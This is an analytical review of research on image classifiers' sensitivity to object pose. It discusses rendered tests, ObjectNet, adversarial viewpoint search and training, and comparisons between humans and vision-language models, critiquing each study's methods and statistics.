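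Inception-v3 gave the photograph and the render the same top label in 40 of the 56 pairs (71.43%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points). The labels had to match exactly, out of 1,000 options, whether or not they were correct. This is stricter than requiring both to be right or both to be wrong. A mismatch might come from a flaw in the render, an imprecise pose or the network's general instability. The result is only indirect evidence about the images behind the 3.09% figure, because the renders came from the second, lower-quality renderer and the 17 object models are not the 30 used in the main experiments.

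In a larger check of the 30 main objects, Alcorn and colleagues collected five photographs per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified, 150 in all, and again rendered the 3D model in the same pose and surroundings. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the renders when the photograph looked unlike those in ImageNet, and about 55% when it looked ordinary.

The 98.3% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because Inception-v3 fails on about 97% of random poses of a typical object. Renders in strange poses would have failed almost as often even if their results had no connection to those for photographs. The sample also contains no photographs of strange poses that the network recognised, so it can't be used to estimate how often a render fails where a photograph would succeed, which is the point of the objection.

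The 45% of pairs in which the render was easier for the network than the photograph are more useful evidence. The 3D models in those pairs may have been more typical examples of their class. If rendering flaws regularly caused errors, the network should have misclassified these renders of ordinary views too. Together with the network's high accuracy on upright objects, this makes it unlikely that renders are harder in general, though they could still be harder in unusual poses.

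### ObjectNet

Neither team photographed more than a few dozen objects. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had thousands of people photograph their own belongings in poses chosen by a computer. The test set has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes of household object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

A worker received the name of an object and checked whether there was one at home. An animated box with labelled faces, such as "front" and "top" for a chair, then showed how to turn the object. The worker carried it to one of four rooms, turned it to match the box on the phone's screen, and photographed it from above, from the side or at 45°. The software chose each rotation at random from 50 spread over a sphere. Workers matched the requested rotation to within about 20°, and the actual rotations were less evenly spread than the requested ones because some objects are hard to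 balance. The 5,982 workers took 95,824 pictures, and the researchers discarded about half, many of them because the worker had photographed a screen.

Six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes. ResNet-152 labelled 29% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly. Seven human annotators who listed the objects in each ObjectNet scene were right about 95% of the time.

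Drills were among the easiest ObjectNet classes for ResNet-152, which recognised 60% to 80% of the drills, plungers and safety pins but fewer than 5% of the plates and pitchers. A class average doesn't show how accuracy varies with rotation, and ResNet-152 is a stronger network than the ResNet-18 used in the rendered tests. Still, accuracy would not reach 60% if drills were unrecognisable in most orientations. Either real drills are less pose-sensitive than the few 3D models tested, or people seldom managed to photograph drills in their worst poses.

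### Why the drop is not a measure of pose sensitivity

In ObjectNet, rotation, viewpoint and background room all changed together, along with the objects, lighting and cameras. Barbu and colleagues tried to estimate how much each of the first three factors contributed to the drop in accuracy. For one factor at a time, they ranked its settings by accuracy within each class, then averaged the accuracy at each rank over all classes. The gap between the best and worst settings was about 20 points for rotation and 15 points each for viewpoint and background. They conclude that the three factors explain much of the drop, because accuracy mostly recovers when they keep only the best settings.

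Ranking before averaging turns chance differences into apparent effects. The shared classes have about 164 photographs each, or 41 per room. For a class with an accuracy of 29%, each room's score has a standard error of about 7 points, and the best of four rooms would beat the worst by nearly 15 points on average even if the room made no difference. For three viewpoints, the corresponding gap is about 10 points. The background result could therefore be mostly chance, while chance would leave about 5 points of the viewpoint result unexplained. Rotation is harder to judge because a class has only about three photographs for each of 50 rotations, and Barbu and colleagues warn that some rotations are missing for some classes. Keeping only the best settings has the same flaw, since it selects groups that scored well by chance along with easy ones.

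Photographs of objects at difficult rotations may also be harder to classify for reasons other than pose. A mug stands upright by itself, but someone usually has to hold it to photograph it upside down or tilted. Borji found many pictures in which a hand covers part of the object. If hands appear more often in photographs of objects in unusual poses, a comparison between rotations would count the effect of the hand as an effect of pose.

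Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the photographs to test whether their general look explained the low accuracy. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class, and to 50% with 64. They argue that these gains are small compared with about 37 points on other data sets, so the difficulty must come from the controlled factors. But retraining the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so it also could not fix them if they responded badly to clutter or dim light.

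### The dispute over cropping and labels

ImageNet pictures often show one object in close-up, whereas ObjectNet pictures often include other things in the room. Borji argued that the original test therefore did not separate recognising an object from finding it. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran the networks only on the parts of the photographs inside the boxes.

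| Comparison | Gain from using boxes |
|---|---|
| Borji's boxes against the published whole-image scores | 10 to 15 points |
| Borji's boxes against whole images, both run with his code | 20 to 30 points |

The second comparison keeps the software constant, but Borji's whole-image scores were lower than the published ones, perhaps because he did not average over altered copies of each picture. His first version of the analysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), put the gain over the published scores at about 10 points. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports a solid improvement with his boxes on a different family of networks, so the effect doesn't depend on his code. Borji estimates that, even on generous assumptions, a gap of at least 15 points remains.

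Cropping removes clutter but also enlarges the object to fill the frame, so some of the gain may come from a more familiar apparent size. ResNet-152 and the other networks did much better on bananas with cropped boxes than with whole scenes (70.3% against 26.88% in the comparison that Borji reports), but that comparison can't show whether clutter or small size lowered the scores on whole scenes. Pasting the enlarged object into a cluttered scene, or leaving it small on a plain background, would separate the two effects.

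The remaining gap is also larger than a like-for-like comparison would give, because Borji compared cropped ObjectNet pictures with uncropped ImageNet ones. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, cropped ImageNet photographs to their largest labelled object and found that the accuracy of eight recent models fell by 5.6 to 11 points. Tight crops remove helpful context as well as clutter, so cropping both sets might narrow the gap further, although these models are much newer than those Borji tested.

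Wrong labels account for less. Volkov and colleagues took the photographs on which two dissimilar models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, chose the same label. In ObjectNet there were 11,916 of these, and the shared answer contradicted the official label in 8.96% of them. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the two models' shared answers were wrong 5.30% of the time. The excess gives an estimate of the mislabelled photographs:

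(0.0896 − 0.0530) × 11,916 ≈ 436

The 436 photographs are 2.3% of the 18,574. Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound, assuming that the models behave alike on both sets. Unusual poses could make this assumption false. Different networks tend to fail on the same poses, so two models might agree on a wrong answer more often in ObjectNet, and some of the 436 photographs may have correct labels.

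### Where scores stood in 2026

ObjectNet remains in use, for example in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which tests vision-language models on it. Volkov and colleagues counted how often GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agree on its photographs, and these counts put limits on the two models' accuracy. The models gave the same label to 11,916 photographs, and that label was the official one for 91.04% of them, or about 10,850. Each model was therefore right on at least 58% of the set, twice ResNet-152's 29% in 2019. They disagreed on the other 6,658 photographs, so at most one of them could be right on each, provided that only one label counts as correct. Their average accuracy therefore cannot exceed about 76%.

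On ImageNet's original labels, the same models averaged about 80%, so their average gap between the two sets is between 3 and 21 points, compared with 40 to 45 for the networks of 2019. These limits are rough because the ImageNet average covers all 1,000 classes. Some of the improvement could also come from test pictures that leaked into training data collected from the web. Barbu and colleagues put a red border on every picture so that others could detect such leaks. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better handling of pose, since better handling of clutter or small objects would raise the scores too.

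### Photographs of one object from several sides

In ObjectNet, an upright mug and an overturned mug can belong to different people and be photographed in different kitchens, so the images differ in more than pose. Photographing the same mug from many sides under fixed light removes these other differences. Madan and colleagues used photographs of this kind, showing toy vehicles on a turntable, but they were studying what networks learn from selected views, and the toys always stood upright.

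Alcorn and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on an ordinary classifier, Inception-v3. They filmed a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from changing angles and gave the network the frames. It recognised all four objects in familiar poses but misclassified them in unusual ones, sometimes with high confidence. These failures can't be rendering artefacts, because no graphics software was involved. The umbrella and the street sign were the two objects that Inception-v3 had recognised most often in random renders, so the network misclassifies real photographs of even comparatively robust objects in some poses.

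The videos show that such failures happen, but they can't show how often, because the researchers selected the misclassified frames. Motion blur and lighting also vary as a filmed object turns, and either could affect the classification. Recording the angle of every frame and keeping the correctly classified ones would make it possible to build a pose heatmap from the same footage. Comparing it with the heatmap from a 3D scan of the same umbrella would show the angles at which results from renders differ from results from photographs.

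## Whether more training views or larger models remove the sensitivity

A network trained on the poses it gets wrong learns to recognise the training objects in almost any pose, but it improves much less on other objects of the same classes. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs plus misclassified renders of their 30 objects. They tested it on random poses of the same objects and of seven held-out objects from the same classes.

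| Median over objects | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Errors, held-out objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Errors with a confidence above 0.7, training objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Errors with a confidence above 0.7, held-out objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

Median accuracy on the held-out objects rose from 0.19% to 10.8%. Some of this gain may come from the backdrop rather than pose, because all the renders had the same plain grey backdrop, which is rare in photographs. A network that linked grey backdrops with the 30 classes and guessed among them at random would be right 3.3% of the time.

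The experiment is a weak test of whether more views help, because each class had only one 3D model in training. AlexNet could learn to name the one school bus in every pose by memorising its lettering and windows, which another bus may not share. Cooper and colleagues found that success at unseen orientations grows with the number of objects a network has seen from all sides. Alcorn and colleagues accept that many more 3D objects might help, but they expect networks that make better use of 3D information to help more.

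### Searching for the hardest views

Rendering takes time, so a trainer has to choose which views to add. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) searches for the viewpoints from which a classifier is most likely to misclassify an object. A viewpoint is the camera's position and rotation, so changing it changes the object's pose relative to the camera. The search starts with 100 pictures of an object from different sides. A neural radiance field (NeRF), a network trained on those pictures, learns the colour and density at each point in space and can then render the object from new viewpoints. The method therefore works on real objects that nobody has modelled in 3D.

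ViewFool looks for a whole distribution of viewpoints, p, and maximises

average of L(v) over viewpoints v drawn from p + λ · H(p)

L(v) is the classifier's loss on the render from viewpoint v, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The entropy term H(p) measures how spread out the distribution of viewpoints is, and λ sets the weight of this term. Without it, the distribution would shrink towards a single worst viewpoint, which a photographer could easily miss by a few degrees. Setting λ to 0.01 increased the standard deviation of yaw from 4.6° to 21.6° and lowered ResNet-50's error rate only from 92.0% to 88.8%. At each of 100 steps, the software renders 50 viewpoints from the current distribution and shifts the distribution towards those with high losses.

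ResNet-50 correctly labelled 80.7% of ordinary views of the 100 test objects, 46.0% of random views and 11.2% of the views found by ViewFool. The random views caused far fewer errors than the random poses of Alcorn and colleagues, probably because the range of views was narrower. Yaw covered the full circle, but a second angle was limited to 30° either way, a third to a 140° range, and the camera remained close to the object. Dong and colleagues set these limits so that people could still recognise the objects.

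The search also worked on real objects. The researchers photographed eight objects with a phone, found the worst viewpoint for each, and filmed the object from near that viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven of them, including a school bus, a shoe and a pineapple. It classified every frame of the eighth, an orange, correctly, which fits the symmetry explanation. Because the frames for each object come from one video and look alike, they are much weaker evidence than 100 separate photographs would be.

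Dong and colleagues used the views they had found that fool ResNet-50 to build ImageNet-V, a test set of 10,000 renders on white backgrounds. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but the highest score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large vision transformer. These are worst-case scores, and they favour networks that differ from ResNet-50, since a view that fools ResNet-50 is less likely to fool a network that works differently.

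### Training on the hardest views

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, turned the search into a training method called VIAT. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights W to minimise the loss on a fixed set of pictures. VIAT minimises the loss on views that a search has chosen to make it as large as possible:

minimise over W: Σ over objects of max over p [average L(v) + λ · H(p)]

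The maximum inside the sum is the ViewFool search, and the outer minimum is training on the views it finds. An object usually has several regions of difficult views, so Ruan and colleagues replaced ViewFool's single cluster of viewpoints with a mixture of 15 clusters. After the first round of training, they saved a lot of computation by updating the search for only one object per class in each round. They also let objects in the same class share clusters, because they had noticed that different sofas, for example, are difficult from similar directions. The network trained on 32 ordinary photographs for every render.

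They built 1,000 synthetic 3D objects for this purpose, ten in each of 100 ImageNet classes, and held back one object per class for testing. This is a much better test than the AlexNet experiment because it has nine training objects per class instead of one. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the 100 classes and on the hardest views of the held-out objects. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

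| Renders added to training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, hardest views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, hardest views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Familiar views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| Hardest views (VIAT) | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

VIAT raised accuracy on the hardest views by 51 points for ResNet-50 and 54 for the transformer, and changed accuracy on photographs by less than half a point. Unusual views account for only part of the gain. Adding familiar views alone raised accuracy by 10 points for ResNet-50 and 17 for the transformer, probably because the networks adapted to rendered images.

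Random views gave the transformer about 70% of VIAT's improvement without any search, so Ruan and colleagues are too harsh on them when they write that familiar and random views have "great limitations" as training material. The search mattered more for ResNet-50, where random views gave about half of the improvement. Engstrom and colleagues found an even larger advantage for worst-case training when they rotated ordinary photographs.

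The NeRFs were built from pictures taken only from the upper hemisphere around each object. The results are therefore weak evidence about how classifiers handle views of an object's underside, such as when a bus is overturned.

### Gains on photographs

VIAT helped much less on most sets of photographs than on renders. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on five other test sets.

| Test set | No renders added | Random views | VIAT |
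|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V (renders) | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% |
| MIRO | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% |
| CO3D | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% |
| ObjectNet | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% |
| ImageNet-R | 45.06% | 45.09% | 46.51% |

The gain of 8 points on MIRO is the best evidence that VIAT also helps with real objects. MIRO has images of 120 objects from viewpoints spread over a sphere, so it contains many unusual views. CO3D consists of videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects, most of them upright, so a network that improved only on rare views would gain little on CO3D.

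The small gain on ObjectNet, 1.5 points, is more disappointing because its objects do appear in random rotations. However, new views can't fix the errors that clutter and small objects cause there. The gain may not even reflect better handling of pose, since accuracy rose by the same amount on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other depictions. On Objectron, a collection of videos of real objects, the gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 points for cameras.

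Ruan and colleagues also published ImageNet-V+, a set of about 100,000 renders from difficult viewpoints. The best of 40 ordinary classifiers scored 29.37% on it, while the transformer trained with VIAT scored 75.49%. The comparison favours VIAT, because ImageNet-V+ shows 1,000 synthetic objects from the same 100 classes used in VIAT's training. These are apparently the same 1,000 objects the researchers had built for VIAT, which trained on 900 of them.

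Searching for bad views cannot prove that a network has none left. A companion paper by Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, therefore adds a method called ViewRS, which calculates a certified radius, the largest viewpoint change for which it guarantees that the label stays the same.

*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) further trains vision-language encoders such as CLIP, again so that different views of an object get the same answer. CLIP names an object by comparing the picture with written class names, so it can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels. The table covers three encoder sizes.

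| Encoder | Weights trained | ImageNet photographs, after | ImageNet-V+, before | ImageNet-V+, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 6.6 of 151 million | 67.8% | 37.1% | 59.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.6 of 149 million | 69.7% | 44.2% | 61.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 11.8 of 428 million | 77.3% | 53.2% | 69.8% |

Accuracy on ImageNet photographs changed by no more than 2.1 points. The larger encoder scored higher on ImageNet-V+ both before and after tuning, but the smallest encoder after tuning beat the largest one before tuning. Training 4% of the weights on suitable views therefore improved the small encoder's accuracy more than nearly tripling its size would have. Each tuned encoder still scored about 8 points lower on the difficult renders than on photographs.

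### Larger networks and larger training sets

Most users of a classifier do not retrain it on renders, but they can choose a larger one. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) compared 38 networks that had 22 million to 645 million weights and were trained on one million to 3.6 billion images.

Abbas and Deny's test set, ObjectPose, contains 17 3D objects, including an airliner, a forklift, a tank and a rocking chair. They rotated each object in steps of 2° about three axes, one at a time, against three backgrounds (two fitting photographs and plain grey), which gives 17 × 3 × 3 × 180 = 27,540 images. They avoided rotations that produce ordinary views. For example, they rolled a truck from two starting positions and pitched it from another, but did not yaw it. Images within 10° of the upright pose served as the baseline.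 ResNet-50 had to recognise each object in more than 90% of these, which avoids the problem of low baselines.

Turning the objects lowered accuracy by an average of 29.5 points, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. These drops are all much smaller than the one Alcorn and colleagues measured for Inception-v3, partly because the objects in ObjectPose stayed centred and close to the camera and turned about only one axis at a time. When Abbas and Deny combined all three rotations, accuracy fell by a further 6 to 16.5 points.

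Convolutional networks and transformers had similar problems, as did networks trained with and without labels. The size of the training set mattered more. Networks trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes did worst, those trained on a larger version of ImageNet did better, and most of the best had trained on hundreds of millions of images or more.

The network with the drop of 14.5 points was Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which has 480 million weights and trained on 300 million images. A version with 66 million weights trained on the same images but did no better than many networks with less training data, so a network apparently needs to be large to benefit from that many images. The SWAG networks trained on 3.6 billion images and did not beat EfficientNet-L2, which shows that more images alone were not enough. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's training included rotated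 and sheared images, whereas SWAG's used only cropping and flipping.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of model size or training data, because the networks also differ in other ways. Only the Noisy Student and SWAG networks combined a very large training set with further training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP trained on 400 million images without that further step, and it did worse than expected for a training set of that size. Training one design on 1, 10, 100 and 300 million images from the same source would show how much the number of images matters.

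For all 38 networks, accuracy was lowest when the object had turned by 90° in depth. For most, accuracy was only slightly higher with in-plane rotation. The networks differed more in how the background affected them. The weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright behind the turned object, whereas the best networks did better when the whole picture turned. Abbas and Deny infer that weaker networks use clues from an upright background and that the best ones lose accuracy when object and background don't match. Consistent with this, removing the natural backgrounds made the best networks more accurate on the turned objects.

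Making the turned objects smaller reduced every network's accuracy further. With all three rotations and a range of sizes, accuracy was between 24.5 and 78.2 points below the upright baseline, and EfficientNet-L2 was right 75% of the time. A simple product predicted the result well for most networks:

accuracy when turned and shrunk ≈ accuracy when turned × accuracy when shrunk

A network that scores 0.80 on turned objects and 0.75 on small ones should therefore score about 0.60 on objects that are both. If the same rule held for a third difficulty with an accuracy of 0.80, the score would fall to 0.48, so a network that is fairly accurate under each difficulty alone may fail often when several occur together. The formula uses averages over many angles and sizes, so it does not rule out strong interactions at particular settings, such as the failure on the orange at 2x zoom in the mountains.

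On about 10,000 CO3D photographs from ten classes, the same networks scored an average of 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs with mostly familiar views. Four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. This is encouraging for ordinary changes of viewpoint, but CO3D contains few of the tipped and overturned poses that cause the most errors in ObjectPose.

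### Comparison with people

Some views may not contain enough information for anyone to name the object. Abbas and Deny note that a jeep seen from below could be any sort of car. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people recognise objects in poses that confuse networks.

Researchers rendered 51 objects without a background and used EfficientNet-L2 to sort the rotated views. The final set had 51 upright images, 51 rotated images EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 45 it had mislabelled. For each image, a person or model chose between the correct name and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's predictions, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

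Half of the 24 participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds, followed by half a second of flickering coloured noise to interrupt processing. All of them then saw the same images again with no time limit and took about two seconds per answer.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
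| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With unlimited time, people did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones. At 150 milliseconds they were still 21 points ahead of the image classifiers and slightly ahead of GPT-4o, and they fell to the classifiers' level only at 40 milliseconds. The rotated images therefore contained enough information to choose between the two names, but most of the models failed to use it.

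People probably score higher in the two-choice format than they would if they had to name the object unaided. Choosing between two names is closer to the verification task, in which Liter and Bülthoff found no effect of unusual views. Ollikka and colleagues add that seeing the names lets people reconsider an image they had not recognised at first. Vision-language models can do this too, but the image classifiers can't, because they score all 1,000 labels without being given the two choices.

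The choice of images also disadvantages networks, because EfficientNet had already mislabelled nearly half of the rotated views. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% accuracy on the rotated images that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 54.2% on those it had mislabelled. If EfficientNet mislabelled a fifth of all random rotations, the classifiers' average over such rotations would be roughly 0.8 × 80.0% + 0.2 × 54.2% = 74.8%. People would still be more than 20 percentage points ahead, because their accuracy was close to 100% on both groups.

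The best of the five classifiers, SWAG, scored only 70.1% on rotated objects despite its 3.6 billion training images. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that training set size did not affect performance, which seems to contradict Abbas and Deny. But the five networks came from the top of the earlier ranking and all had large training sets, so there was little variation to measure. EfficientNet-L2, the most robust network in the earlier study, was excluded because the researchers had used its errors to choose the images.

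### Whether people and networks make the same errors

Similar accuracy does not mean similar errors. To compare errors, Ollikka and colleagues counted how often two observers were both right or both wrong on an image, then corrected for chance. If their accuracies are p and q, the agreement expected by chance is

c = p · q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and the error consistency is

κ = (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c)

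Two observers who are each right on 70% of images would agree on 58% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and a κ of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same images.

The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with those of people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds, a statistically significant difference. The choice of images contributes to this, because networks similar to EfficientNet would tend to find the same half of the rotated images difficult.

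Individual errors suggest how the networks and people might differ. The networks labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while people mostly chose correctly. Jellyfish were easy for the networks but hard for people, who may have had time to see only a rounded shape that could also be a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. They did not vary structure and detail separately, so this is a hypothesis based on selected examples.

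People do better with extra viewing time, which suggests another reason why larger networks may not be enough. Signals in the brain travel back and forth between visual areas, and the noise shown after each image is thought to interrupt this exchange. The five classifiers pass each image through their layers only once, so they can't spend longer on a difficult view. However, people could also use the extra time to collect more visual information. The experiment does not separate these explanations or test whether a network with feedback connections would do better.

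### Vision-language models on rotated objects

Gemini 1.5 nearly matched people, so at least some 2024 models could choose the right name for most rotated objects in this test. The reason is unclear, but Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have trained on more images or more rotated objects, or that it may use the two names to reinterpret the picture. Its training data could also have included the test objects, since their 3D models were available online.

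The lower scores are also hard to interpret. Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%, but some of its errors may have been refusals to choose, because any answer other than the two names counted as wrong. Rewording the question affected the results, but swapping the order of the names did not. The researchers chose wording that worked well for all the models.

No published test appears to compare how well the vision-language models of late 2026 name the same objects upright and rotated. In the closest recent results, GPT-5.4's score on ObjectNet also depends on clutter, lighting and apparent size, and Leinberger tested image encoders, which do not answer questions.

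Naming a rotated object is also a different task from reporting its orientation. A model might name an overturned mug but fail to report that it is upside down, or correctly report that an object points left but fail to identify it. The arrow task of Fan and colleagues measured only the ability to report orientation. Training for invariance could make the two tasks conflict. If an encoder gave the same output for every view of a mug, a classifier could name the mug in any pose, but no later step could recover its orientation from that output. Deciding whether two views show the same object is a third task, which a model can sometimes do by comparing surface details without naming the object.

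A new test of naming would need 3D objects that have never been online, so that no model could have seen them in training. It should have models name each object both with and without a list of choices, since a model that does well only with the list may be using the names to work out what the object is.
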